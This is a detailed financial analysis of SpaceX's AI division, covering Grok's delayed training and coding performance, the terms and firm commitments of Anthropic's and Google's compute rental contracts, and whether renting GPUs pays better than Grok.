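The delay affected Grok 4.8. IT之家 reported that in mid-September Musk expected the 2.5-trillion-parameter model to finish training within the week. On 10 November he said it had completed the first stage, learning to predict text, and had moved on to reinforcement learning. He said the rewrite was one reason for the wait. The team had also extensively revised the examples it uses to teach the model how to respond.

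Poor software would help explain why the company got so little from so many chips, and why some sat idle in 2025. But most of the evidence for this comes from Musk, and a software problem that his engineers have just fixed is less embarrassing for him than weak research. The performance of Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 on the new software will help test this explanation.

### Data and the late start in coding

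According to The Information, Musk's company made the Cursor deal because it couldn't catch up with the leaders in coding. Coding is a large market, and it also helps AI companies improve their models. A computer can run a program and check whether it works, so coding tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning. Professionals who use a coding tool all day also leave a record of which suggestions they accept and where the model goes wrong. A company that starts late has fewer of these records, which makes it harder to build a tool programmers want to use.

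Grok's coding results were mixed. In July, Grok 4.5 running in SpaceX's coding tool matched GPT-5.5 and scored just below Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. In October, Artificial Analysis added a harder test, FrontierCode 2.0, in which models change real software projects and succeed if a project's maintainer would accept the result. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 46% of the tasks and Grok 4.6 on about 20%.

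SpaceX's plans suggest that it also sees data as a weakness. It bought Cursor partly for Cursor's records, and it plans to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX has produced in a quarter of a century. Musk said in August that he expected this to make Grok "by far the best engineer". Rocket and satellite data might well help with engineering, though Grok 4.7 already did well on the electrical engineering test. It is less obvious how such data would help with ordinary programming or office work. Cursor's records are closer to the work customers pay for, but SpaceX completed the purchase only in mid-August, five weeks before it released Grok 4.7.

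Of these explanations, the software and the late start in coding have the best support. Both were problems before SpaceX had any tenants, and neither is a shortage of chips. SpaceX has put months of engineering work into fixing the software and $60 billion of its shares into catching up in coding.

### How far compute goes

Computing power still matters a great deal. xAI couldn't have reached first place in two years without it, and Anthropic, whose models Musk admires, wants so much that it rents from a competitor. But installed capacity is a poor guide to how much training a developer can do. The amount of training also depends on how much of the hardware is running, how much of its time goes to training, and how well the software uses it.

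Suppose one company has 1.0 gigawatt of chips, keeps half of them busy and uses 40% of the busy ones for training, so it trains on 0.2 gigawatts. A second company has only 0.4 gigawatts but keeps 90% busy and uses 60% of those for training, which comes to about 0.22 gigawatts. The second company uses slightly more computing power for training, with less than half the hardware. If its software and data are also better, each chip will do more to improve its model.

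Moonshot AI has done more with what is probably much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, and Moonshot shares China's portion with much larger companies. Its Kimi K3 still scored three points above Grok 4.5 in July. Grok 4.6 narrowly passed Kimi K3 in August, but Kimi K3.1 Pro led Grok 4.6 by 15 points on the October index.

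## What have Anthropic and Google agreed to pay, and when can they leave?

Under the current contracts, Anthropic could pay SpaceX as much as $120.5 billion by the end of 2029, and Google about $30 billion. Neither company has committed to paying close to that much, because after an initial period either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice.

SpaceX chose not to file the Anthropic contracts with the US securities regulator, the SEC, so the public terms come from the companies' summaries for investors. Anthropic's first terms in the table are from SpaceX's prospectus of 3 June. The enlarged terms are from Anthropic's draft prospectus of 26 October, as quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Google's terms are from a SpaceX filing of 5 June, covered in *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (Reuters, 2026).

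| | Anthropic, first terms | Anthropic, enlarged terms | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Signed 3 May 2026 | Signed and amended between May and October 2026 | Signed 5 June 2026 |
| Hardware | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs | The same plus perhaps 220,000 to 480,000 more (estimate explained below) | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion, less in May and June 2026 | About $3.1 billion once all capacity is running, expected in December 2026 | $920 million from October 2026, less before then |
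| End date | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 | June 2029 |
| Full-term total | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | About $30.4 billion |
| Exit | 90 days' notice by either side, after the first three months | 90 days' notice by either side, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another | 90 days' notice by either side, after 31 December 2026; sooner for Google if the chips are late |

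### Anthropic's first contract

Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May without giving a price. It said it would use all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and would provide over 300 megawatts. The GPUs were H100s, H200s and GB200s, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would also add GB200s at Colossus II during June. Subtracting Colossus 1's GPUs from SpaceX's total of 325,000 implies roughly 100,000 there. The fee also covers ordinary processors, storage and networking.

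SpaceX published the price on 20 May, in the first public version of its prospectus. The contract covers 37 months, 35 of them at the full rate of $1.25 billion a month. Those 35 months come to $43.75 billion, and the reduced payments for May and June bring the total close to the figure in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

### A 180-day lease or a three-year contract?

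The dispute over the length of this contract began because the 20 May version of the prospectus didn't mention any initial period in which the parties had to stay. That version, which Willison (2026) quoted the same day, listed payments through May 2029 and let either party leave on 90 days' notice. On that wording, Anthropic could have given notice immediately and left in August.

On 28 May Musk gave a different account on X. He called the deal "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter" and wrote that "SpaceX has not committed to leasing Colossus for years". According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he also said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the computing power back, and that the deal might end or be renewed at a higher or lower price.

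This mattered because SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and investors would value three years of rent very differently from six months. Campbell argued in *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* that the prospectus should have included the guaranteed 180 days of revenue from the start. By 3 June SpaceX had added the missing condition that either side could give 90 days' notice only "after the initial three-month period".

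Musk's figure of 180 days was right if it included the notice period, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. But he wrote "thereafter," which read literally means 180 days followed by another 90. That would have kept both companies in the contract until late January 2027. Under the prospectus, either could have left by about the end of October 2026.

Musk's talk of renewal was also misleading, because the contract runs to May 2029 without renewal unless one side gives notice to end it. Musk gave roughly the shortest time the contract could last, while the prospectus gave the longest. SpaceX's third-quarter report gives both the full term and the notice period, describing its cloud contracts as "typically three years and terminable by either party upon 90 days' notice".

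Neither company left after 180 days. By then, they had agreed to a much bigger deal.

### The enlarged agreements

In the October draft prospectus for its own share sale, Anthropic said it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX since May and would spend up to $120.5 billion under them. The monthly fee at full delivery is about two and a half times the June figure.

Anthropic's fee rises by about $1.85 billion a month, which would rent roughly 480,000 more GPUs at its original rate per chip. At Google's rate, which is more than twice as high, the same money would rent about 220,000. Both estimates assume that the increase pays for more chips rather than a higher price for the old ones.

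SpaceX's accounts show the payments growing. The company doesn't name its large customers in them, but one listed as Customer B supplied 34.5% of third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report of 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic. The amount is consistent with that, since it averages $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June fee and the new one.

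Customer B also supplied 19.5% of second-quarter revenue and 24.2% of revenue for the first nine months. Together with SpaceX's first-quarter revenue of $4.69 billion, these percentages imply that Anthropic's rent came to roughly $1.5 billion in the second quarter. At the full rate, May and June would have cost $2.5 billion, so the "reduced fee" that SpaceX never published was probably about 60% of the full one. (Rounding in the percentages could move the $1.5 billion by about $100 million either way.)

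SpaceX had cited the 90-day exit to explain why it didn't need to file the contracts. On 29 May the SEC's staff asked whether it had considered filing them. US rules require a company to file even a routine contract if its business substantially depends on it. SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the exit was inconsistent with such dependence, and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left.

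That argument is weaker now that one customer supplies over a third of SpaceX's revenue and neither side can give notice on the enlarged agreements until 2027. SpaceX may still be right that it could find other customers, but that depends on the market for chips when Anthropic leaves.

### How much does Anthropic have to pay?

The $120.5 billion is a ceiling, which Anthropic can reduce or cancel under certain conditions, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out. To find the part that Anthropic can't avoid, we have to add up the fees until the earliest date on which it could leave. The public terms leave some gaps, so the calculation needs several assumptions:

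- The $120.5 billion includes everything since May 2026.
- SpaceX's revenue from Customer B is what Anthropic paid.
- SpaceX delivers all the capacity on time, so the full $3.1 billion fee starts on 1 December.
- The initial periods end on the last days of January and March 2027. Anthropic gives notice immediately afterwards and pays for the next three months.
- Anthropic owes no cancellation fee. SpaceX told the SEC that either side could leave the original agreements "without adverse contractual consequences", and the calculation assumes that this is still true.

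Anthropic could then leave one agreement at the end of April 2027 and the other at the end of June. The companies haven't said how the $3.1 billion monthly fee is divided between the two agreements. From December, Anthropic would owe between about $15.5 billion and $21.7 billion, which is five months of fees if nearly all of the money belonged to the agreement that can end in April and seven months if nearly all of it belonged to the other.

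| Period | Monthly fee | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May to September 2026 | From SpaceX's reported revenue | About $6.5 billion |
| October and November 2026 | Between $1.7 billion and $3.1 billion | $3.4 billion to $6.2 billion |
| December 2026 to the earliest exit | $3.1 billion | $15.5 billion to $21.7 billion |
| Total | | $25.4 billion to $34.4 billion |

Anthropic's firm commitment is therefore about $30 billion, a quarter of the headline figure. It has already used up the first two rows of the table. From the start of December, it is committed to between $15.5 billion and $21.7 billion of the roughly $109 billion it could still spend.

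The total depends on how the notice clause works. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic could give notice at the beginning of January and March, which would reduce the total by $3.1 billion. If Anthropic could give notice during the initial periods and leave on the day they end, the total would fall by $9.3 billion, to between $16 billion and $25 billion. Even the highest estimate is less than 30% of $120.5 billion.

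The same method gives about $6.5 billion for the original contract: $1.5 billion for May and June, and $5 billion for the four months to the end of October. That was 14% of the contract's headline value. In June and July, Cape Fear Advisors put the most Anthropic could owe at $3.8 billion, because it counted only the 90-day notice period and left out the initial three months. Both the firm amount and its share of the headline value have risen since the original contract, so SpaceX's income from Anthropic is more secure now than when it sold its shares.

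The end date has probably moved too. At $3.1 billion a month from December, Anthropic would reach the $120.5 billion maximum in October or November 2029. If the agreements still ended in May 2029, it would have spent about $15 billion to $18 billion less than that. Anthropic's phrase "extending into 2029" would allow a later end date, but the maximum may instead include room for capacity that Anthropic hasn't ordered yet.

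Anthropic seems to regard at least some of this as short-term spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives a third-quarter figure for short-term computing that almost exactly matches Customer B's $5.03 billion. The match could be a coincidence, since Anthropic may have had other short-term suppliers. Rijo also reports that Anthropic's computing commitments total $895.4 billion, so even the full $120.5 billion would equal only about 13% of that total.

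### Google's contract

Under its simpler contract, Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, a total of $30.4 billion over 33 months. SpaceX was to install the chips gradually until the end of September, while Google paid a reduced fee.

Unlike its summary of the Anthropic contract, SpaceX's summary of the Google contract includes a delivery deadline. If SpaceX failed to provide the agreed number of GPUs by 30 September, it had one more month to do so. After that, Virginia Business reported, Google could terminate immediately or keep using the chips it had received and pay proportionally less. For example, if SpaceX delivered 99,000 of the 110,000 chips, Google could keep using them for $828 million a month.

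Cape Fear Advisors concluded from these terms that SpaceX hadn't yet installed the chips when it signed. A company with 110,000 idle GPUs would have had little reason to wait until October to charge the full price. SpaceX says Anthropic's first deal used spare capacity, but it probably had to buy and install hardware before it could supply Google.

If SpaceX met the deadline, neither side can give notice until after 31 December, so the earliest either can leave is about 1 April 2027. Google must then pay $5.5 billion for the six months from October to March, or 18% of the full-term total, plus the reduced fees from before October. If SpaceX missed both the deadline and the extra month, the amount Google is committed to pay could be much smaller.

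In November, The New York Times put Google's payments at roughly $800 million a month, below the $920 million in SpaceX's filing. The filing is the better source for the contract price because SpaceX had to describe the terms accurately to investors, and it gave an exact amount. The lower figure can't be a rounded version of $920 million, but it could be what Google actually pays. A shortfall in delivery would lower the fee, and $800 million would correspond to about 96,000 chips, but there is no direct evidence of such a shortfall.

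### Other rental business

ZURB's *spacex now rents ai compute to anthropic and google* also lists Reflection AI and Cursor as customers. Reflection AI is an American startup that develops models anyone can download. The list is weak evidence for the Reflection deal and doesn't include how much Reflection pays. Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, so any fee it pays only moves money within the company.

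In August SpaceX also announced $6.7 billion of computing business on six-month terms, or about $1.1 billion a month. Much of this is probably Anthropic's, so adding it to the Anthropic and Google totals would be a mistake. Anthropic was enlarging its agreements at the time, and a six-month term starting in August would end in January 2027, when one of Anthropic's initial periods also ends. Google's contract doesn't match these terms because it runs for 33 months.

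SpaceX's third-quarter revenue supports this reading. Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the quarter at the original $1.25 billion a month, but SpaceX received about $5.03 billion from Customer B. Anthropic was therefore already paying for extra capacity.

The accounts also make another customer of that size unlikely. Customer B and advertising on X made up all but $2 billion of the AI division's $7.56 billion in revenue, and the remainder included Grok subscriptions, Cursor and Google's reduced fee. A separate customer paying $1.1 billion a month from the beginning of August would have added $2.2 billion, more than that entire remainder. Other customers could still account for some of the $6.7 billion if they started later or paid less at first.

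## Do SpaceX's accounts show that renting pays better than Grok?

SpaceX's accounts show that its AI division currently earns far more from renting out GPUs than from selling Grok. The new rental income took the division from heavy losses to a small profit in two quarters. But Musk's reported claim compares two uses of the same chips, and the accounts don't show what Grok would have earned with the chips that SpaceX rented out.

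The table gives the division's results in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from SpaceX's share-sale documents, as reported by Tunguz and Benzinga, and the figures for the first half of 2026 come from SpaceX's second-quarter results. The third-quarter revenue and capital expenditure come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

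| Period | Revenue | Operating income | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital expenditure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, full year | 3.20 | −6.4 | −1.2 | 12.7 |
| First quarter 2026 | 0.82 | −2.47 | −0.61 | 7.72 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 2.56 | −1.26 | 1.15 | 15.83 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 7.56 | 0.43 | about 5 (estimate) | 16.44 |

The AI division's third-quarter operating income of $431 million fits the company-wide figures that Gerut reports. SpaceX's total operating income was $2.79 billion, of which the division containing Starlink earned $2.37 billion. That leaves about $0.42 billion for AI and rockets together, so the rocket division roughly broke even.

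The AI division's adjusted EBITDA for that quarter is an estimate. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) gives $8.8 billion for the whole company. If depreciation and share-based pay in the other two divisions stayed at their second-quarter levels, those divisions contributed about $3.6 billion, which leaves roughly $5.2 billion for AI. Depreciation probably accounts for most of the difference between that estimate and the $431 million.

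The profit is also small compared with the investment. The division spent $52.7 billion on buildings and equipment between the start of 2025 and September 2026. At the third-quarter rate, it would earn about $1.7 billion a year from operations, or 3% of what it spent. SpaceX pays an average of almost 5.9% interest on the bonds it sold in June. Much of the new hardware wasn't earning anything yet, so the return should improve as SpaceX switches it on. But the $52.7 billion doesn't include the $60 billion of shares that SpaceX paid for Cursor.

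### How much of the revenue was rent?

The AI division brought in 52% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue of $14.575 billion. That share includes Grok, Cursor and advertising on X as well as chip rental, so rental alone accounted for less than 52%. In 2025, advertising brought in $1.84 billion, more than half of the "AI" revenue, according to *Financial Review*, an unofficial compilation of SpaceX's figures (jmaietta, 2026).

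We can estimate the rent by subtracting everything else:

| Third quarter 2026 | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Division revenue | 7.56 |
| Less advertising on X | 0.54 |
| Less Cursor | 0.61 |
| Less Grok, X subscriptions and data | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Compute rentals | 5.7 to 5.9 |

Only the range for Grok, X subscriptions and data is a guess. In the first quarter, before Anthropic became a tenant, the division earned $475 million from everything except advertising. In the second quarter it earned $2.19 billion. SpaceX attributed $1.6 billion of that to the new rental contracts, so the rest had grown to about $594 million. If it grew by the same percentage again, it would reach about $740 million. The low end of the range is the first-quarter level, and a fall back to that level is unlikely because SpaceX said more people were using Grok.

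Rentals therefore supplied about 40% of SpaceX's revenue. The share could not have been higher than 44%, even if Grok, X subscriptions and data had brought in nothing. It is unlikely to have been lower than 34.5%, the share of revenue that came from Customer B alone, apparently Anthropic.

The claim could soon become roughly true. Anthropic's and Google's full monthly fees total about $4.0 billion. In August SpaceX forecast that its December revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion, or $8.3 billion a month. If the forecast is right and both companies pay in full, their fees will make up about 48% of that month's revenue.

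SpaceX owned Cursor for only about six and a half weeks of the quarter, and in that time Cursor brought in roughly $13 million a day. Grok, X subscriptions and data together brought in at most about $8 million a day. SpaceX's best-selling AI product is therefore one it bought, and the comparison between renting and SpaceX's own products looks less one-sided with Cursor included than with Grok alone.

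### How much of the rent became profit

In the first quarter of 2026, the division had revenue of $818 million and costs of $3.29 billion. These are the closest figures we have to its results without renting computing power to other companies.

In the next quarter the division's revenue rose by $1.74 billion, mostly from rent, while its costs rose by $0.53 billion. Adjusted EBITDA, which excludes depreciation and share-based pay, rose by $1.76 billion, slightly more than revenue, so its other costs did not rise. On the August call SpaceX said the new contracts brought "high incremental EBITDA margins as we monetized available compute capacity".

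We would expect this when a company rents out machines it already has. SpaceX had already bought the chips, put up the building and hired the technicians. Depreciation on a chip is the same whether Anthropic uses it, Grok runs on it or it sits idle, so SpaceX can ignore depreciation when deciding how to use a chip it owns, but not when deciding whether to buy another.

In the third quarter, revenue rose by another $5.0 billion, but costs rose by $3.3 billion. About 34 cents of each additional dollar reached operating income, compared with 70 cents in the quarter before. Part of the cost increase came with Cursor, which has its own staff and running costs. But EconoTimes reports that the division's costs grew over the year mainly because SpaceX was building more computing infrastructure. Once SpaceX has rented out its idle chips, further rental growth has to come from new ones, which are considerably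 less profitable to rent out.

### Why we can't calculate Grok's profit

SpaceX breaks down the AI division's costs by type of work, not by product. In the second quarter it spent $1.11 billion on "cost of revenue" (the direct cost of supplying customers), $2.18 billion on research and development, and $0.53 billion on sales and administration. Each figure combines Grok with X, and at least some also include the rentals.

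A chip's cost can also move from one line of the accounts to another. SpaceX said the division's costs rose over the previous year mainly because of research and development, which rose mainly because of infrastructure, so it seems to count the chips that train Grok as a research cost. If it rents one out, the depreciation presumably becomes a cost of revenue. Between the first and second quarters, cost of revenue rose by $650 million and research costs fell by $201 million. Moving chips from Grok to Anthropic would have this effect, although there are other possible reasons.

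Even so, Grok almost certainly loses money. In the second quarter, research and development cost more than three and a half times what Grok, X subscriptions and data brought in. For Grok to break even, most of that research money would have to have gone to something else, and the division has no other product that obviously needs so much research.

To calculate the loss, an investor would need Grok's revenue separately from X's. SpaceX would also have to publish how many GPU-hours it uses to train Grok, answer Grok's users and serve tenants, along with the electricity and staff costs of each.

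Even then, the result would depend on what SpaceX charged Grok for its chips. Grok might look profitable if it were charged only for depreciation and electricity, but unprofitable if it were charged the rent that Anthropic would pay for the same machines. Only a calculation using the market rent would show whether SpaceX could earn more by renting the machines out.

SpaceX has the same problem with its rockets. The Primer Desk (2026), an unsigned analysis of the second-quarter filing, points out that SpaceX adds the cost of each Starlink launch to the value of the satellites on board instead of charging Starlink a market price. The rocket division therefore reports no revenue from most of its flights, and outsiders cannot tell what those flights would have earned from paying customers.

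### The rule behind "revenue per GPU"

Musk told his engineers to judge themselves by revenue per GPU. Applied to a single chip, this means SpaceX should rent the chip out if the rent is more than the chip would earn in its best use inside the company. The income SpaceX gives up from that best use is the opportunity cost of renting.

Suppose SpaceX has N chips, keeps x of them for Grok and rents out the rest for r dollars each. If Grok earns G(x) with x chips, SpaceX's total income is G(x) + r(N − x). As long as each extra chip adds less to Grok's income than the one before, the total is highest when one more chip would add exactly r to Grok's income. SpaceX should give Grok more chips if another would add more than r, and rent out more if it would add less.

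The relevant figure is therefore the income from one more chip, called the marginal income, which can be very different from the average. The company in the earlier example has 100 chips. It rents out 60 for $60 a year each and uses the other 40 for a chatbot that brings in $800 a year, an average of $20 per chip. If the company went by the average, it would close the chatbot and rent out all 100 chips for $6,000 a year.

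But suppose that ten chips are enough to serve the chatbot's best customers, who pay $700, and that the other 30 chips add only $100. The company should then keep ten chips for the chatbot and rent out 90, which brings in $700 plus $5,400, or $6,100. An engineer who looked only at the chatbot's average revenue per chip would have shut it down entirely, when it was worth keeping on ten chips.

### Trying the rule on SpaceX

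Under its first contract, Anthropic paid about $3,850 per GPU per month at the full rate. At that price, SpaceX would have had to rent out about 51,000 GPUs for the whole second quarter to match the $594 million it received from Grok, X subscriptions and data.

SpaceX kept far more GPUs than that. By Cape Fear Advisors' conversion, its 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June equal 700,000 to 980,000 GPUs. Subtracting the 325,000 in Anthropic's contract leaves 375,000 to 655,000. To earn as much per GPU on all of these as Anthropic pays, SpaceX's own products would have had to earn seven to thirteen times what they did.

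This overstates the gap, because some of those GPUs were new, idle or waiting for other tenants, and some were probably too old to rent at the rate Anthropic pays. But even if SpaceX was using only 150,000 of them itself, its products earned about a third of what renting out those 150,000 would have brought in. The calculation also counts revenue from X subscriptions and data sales as Grok's, though some of these need few GPUs.

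The result supports the view of Morningstar's Nicolas Owens that renting might bring the better short-term return. But it compares averages, and the rent on one more chip may also differ from the average. SpaceX might have to lower its price if it offered half a million more GPUs at once, though there was no sign of that in 2026. SpaceX's finance chief said in August that the economics were improving with each agreement, and Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic did at first, though possibly for better chips.

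### Revenue is not profit

A company can raise its revenue per GPU without becoming much more profitable. The AI division's revenue per nameplate gigawatt rose from $0.8 billion in the first quarter to $4.4 billion in the third, a more than fivefold improvement by Musk's measure. Over the same period, the division went from an operating loss of $2.5 billion per gigawatt to an operating profit of only $0.25 billion per gigawatt.

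The measure also makes it attractive to use another company's chips. If Anthropic's Claude answers a Grok Bot customer, as Musk plans, SpaceX collects the subscription without using any of the GPUs it keeps for Grok. Its revenue per GPU rises even if it passes most of the money on to Anthropic.

Renting would probably look even better after costs, because a dollar of rent likely leaves more profit than a dollar of Grok subscriptions. A consumer product needs advertising, customer support and constant updates, while a few large tenants need little beyond working machines.

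### Chips that earn nothing until later

Revenue per GPU is most misleading for chips used in training, but SpaceX can still calculate the rent it gives up by using them that way. If it trained a new Grok on 100,000 GPUs for four months, it would give up about $1.5 billion at Anthropic's original rate.

The new model has to earn back the $1.5 billion SpaceX gives up before a better model replaces it. If that takes six months, the new model must add about $256 million a month to SpaceX's income, after the cost of running it. Grok, X subscriptions and data brought in about $198 million a month in the second quarter, so the new model would have to more than double that. If it had only an even chance of succeeding, it would have to earn twice as much when it did succeed. At Google's rate per GPU, SpaceX would give up $3.3 billion.

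Grok could pass this test, since Anthropic's revenue shows how much customers will pay for a leading model. But Grok would have to become much more popular than any version so far, and quickly, because newer models overtook Grok 4.5 within about a week.

If SpaceX also rents out a tenth of the GPUs used for a training run, the run takes longer, and the model comes out when its competitors are stronger. The loss may not show for months, and it may then amount to most of the model's sales. SpaceX therefore has good reason to decide in advance how many chips a run will get and to keep to that number, whatever a tenant offers.

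### What Grok's sales leave out

A strong model could also be worth more to SpaceX than customers pay for it. If Grok 5's training on SpaceX's own data helped staff design a cheaper rocket engine, the savings would appear in the rocket division's results, not in Grok's revenue per GPU. A good model would also give SpaceX a use for its chips if a large tenant left. And the chips SpaceX rents to Anthropic help improve models that compete with Grok, but the accounts don't subtract that harm to Grok from the rental income.

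These benefits are real, but they are so hard to measure that they could justify almost any spending on Grok. Musk seems to give them some weight, since he expects to keep perhaps 10% of SpaceX's compute for training Grok, while a company that cared only about this quarter's revenue per GPU would keep none.

### What the analysts doubt

Analysts who like the rental business tend to point to its size. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, which draws on the research firm PitchBook, calls AI infrastructure a "cash cow" and notes that Anthropic's original $15 billion a year came close to the combined 2025 revenue of SpaceX's rocket and Starlink divisions. This again compares revenue rather than profit. Starlink kept 39% of its 2025 revenue as operating income, while the AI division kept about 6% in its best quarter so far.

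*SpaceX postQ*, an S&P Global research note by Patra and Kapadia (2026), found that the division's second-quarter revenue was 27% above analysts' forecasts. But its capital expenditure was 47.5% above forecasts, and SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed the share price's movements to the company's spending. The shares fell after the second-quarter results and rose after the October ones.

Most of the criticism came in August, while the AI division was still losing money. Peers pointed out in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that SpaceX had burned through $16 billion in a quarter in which it took in $7.8 billion. Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) quotes a critic who called AI a risky bet that was "basically eating up" Starlink's profits. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*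 described Starlink as the only part of SpaceX that made money. That was true then, but the AI division went on to make a profit in the third quarter.

That profit doesn't reduce other doubts. The Primer Desk calls the AI division a "leveraged wager" because SpaceX can't cancel its spending commitments, but its tenants can leave on 90 days' notice. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the AI boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI. SpaceX's two largest known tenants are AI developers, which can keep paying rent only while their customers or investors supply the money.

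These critics doubt that SpaceX will earn back what it is spending on AI, but none of them argues that Grok would have made better use of the chips. Renting could pay better than Grok every quarter, and SpaceX could still fail to recover its spending.

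## How fast does a rented data centre repay its cost, and what if a customer leaves?

SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors on the company's August earnings call that new computing hardware was paying for itself in less than a year, and compared it to inventory that a shop quickly resells. His claim is plausible for chips rented at the price Google agreed to pay, counting from the day they start earning money. At Anthropic's original price, payback would take closer to two years. Both customers can leave before the hardware has paid for itself.

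### The price of a GPU-hour

Google's contract charges $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or $8,360 per GPU. An average month has 730 hours, so Google pays $11.46 per GPU-hour. Anthropic's first contract charges $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs, or $5.27 per GPU-hour.

It isn't clear which chips Google gets, but hardware that SpaceX installed in mid-2026 is most likely from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The main Blackwell models are the B200 and the newer B300, which Nvidia also sells combined with its own general-purpose processors as the GB200 and GB300.

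These chips have no single market price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" prices, which are estimates rather than records of deals. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the lowest advertised price among more than 35 providers. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives both an index of transactions and the median advertised price.

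| Chip or contract | Dollars per GPU-hour | Type of price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's contract | 11.46 | Full fee from October 2026 |
| B300 | 10.85 | Implied, 28 November |
| B200 | 9.52 | Implied, 28 November |
| GB200 | 6.22 | Lowest advertised, early September |
| Anthropic's first contract | 5.27 | Full fee, mixed chips |
| GB300 | 4.31 | Lowest advertised, early September |
| H100 | 3.53 | Median advertised, mid-October |
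| H100 | 2.74 | Transactions, mid-October |

The lowest advertised prices are a poor guide to what a large customer would pay. They can include offers that the provider may interrupt, and they are lower for the newer GB300 than for the GB200. The implied prices are more useful. Google pays 6% more than the implied price for the B300, although we would normally expect a discount for a customer that takes 110,000 chips on a contract of almost three years. Google's fee may include storage and other equipment, but the price also suggests that large blocks of connected chips were scarce when it signed in June.

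Anthropic's lower price may reflect older chips. If the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 were priced at the H100 transaction rate, they would account for about $440 million of the monthly fee. The remaining $810 million would pay for about 105,000 newer chips at Colossus II, at $10.57 an hour each, which is close to Google's rate. This is only a rough check, because Colossus 1 also has some newer chips and H100 prices may have been different in May.

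### What a gigawatt costs

SpaceX doesn't publish the cost of a complete data centre, so we estimate it from the company's total spending. Bavto (2026) puts SpaceX's AI capital expenditure at $0.5 billion in 2023 and $5.6 billion in 2024. With the $52.7 billion spent since then, the total is about $58.8 billion. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts installed by the end of September, so it had spent about $35 billion per gigawatt.

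Part of that money went on chips and buildings that weren't running yet, so $35 billion per gigawatt may be too high. If SpaceX spends another $16 billion or so between October and December, as Johnsen's guidance implies, and reaches its forecast of 2.5 to 3 gigawatts, the average will fall to between $25 billion and $30 billion. But the figure could also be too low for new hardware, since SpaceX spent $46 billion for each gigawatt it added in the second and third quarters. Any chips it leased might not appear in these totals.

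The model below uses $35 billion and the following assumptions:

- **Chips:** One gigawatt holds 500,000 GPUs. This is the low end of Cape Fear Advisors' range, because newer chips draw more power.
- **Construction:** Buildings cost $2.7 billion, a figure that Morningstar took from a draft of SpaceX's prospectus. That leaves about $32 billion for chips, networking and other equipment, or roughly $65,000 per GPU.
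- **Electricity:** The site draws 1.3 gigawatts including cooling and pays 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to $0.8 billion a year. Both numbers are assumptions.
- **Staff, repairs and everything else:** These cost $4.2 billion a year, also an assumption, for total running costs of $5 billion.
- **Interest:** SpaceX borrows the full $35 billion at 5.855%, the average rate on its June bonds, and pays $2.0 billion a year.

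The estimate of running costs is probably too high. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Could Exit 2027 with Up to $1 Trillion*, reports that the AI division had adjusted EBITDA of $5 billion on revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter. The difference is about $2.6 billion, or roughly $6 billion a year for each gigawatt installed. That also covers most of the cost of Grok's researchers, X and Cursor, so running the data centres alone must cost much less.

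### Payback on one gigawatt

The table gives the payback period in two ways. The first divides the purchase price by revenue and ignores running costs. The second divides the purchase price by the cash left after running costs. Both assume that customers rent every chip all year.

| Rental price | Yearly revenue | Yearly cash after running costs | Payback on revenue | Payback on cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
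| Google's contract | $50.2 billion | $45.2 billion | 8 months | 9 months |
| $30 per watt | $30.0 billion | $25.0 billion | 14 months | 17 months |
| Half of Google's price | $25.1 billion | $20.1 billion | 17 months | 21 months |
| Anthropic's first contract | $23.1 billion | $18.1 billion | 18 months | 23 months |

Johnsen's payback time of "less than one year" therefore requires a price close to Google's. At that price, payback on cash takes 12 months even if a gigawatt costs $46 billion instead of $35 billion. At Anthropic's first price, it would take more than 16 months even if a gigawatt cost only $25 billion.

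Johnsen didn't say whether he was counting revenue or cash, or what date he counted from. The starting date matters because a buyer usually pays for chips before they bring in any revenue. If SpaceX pays four months before the first rent arrives, a payback period of nine months from the first rent is 13 months from the payment.

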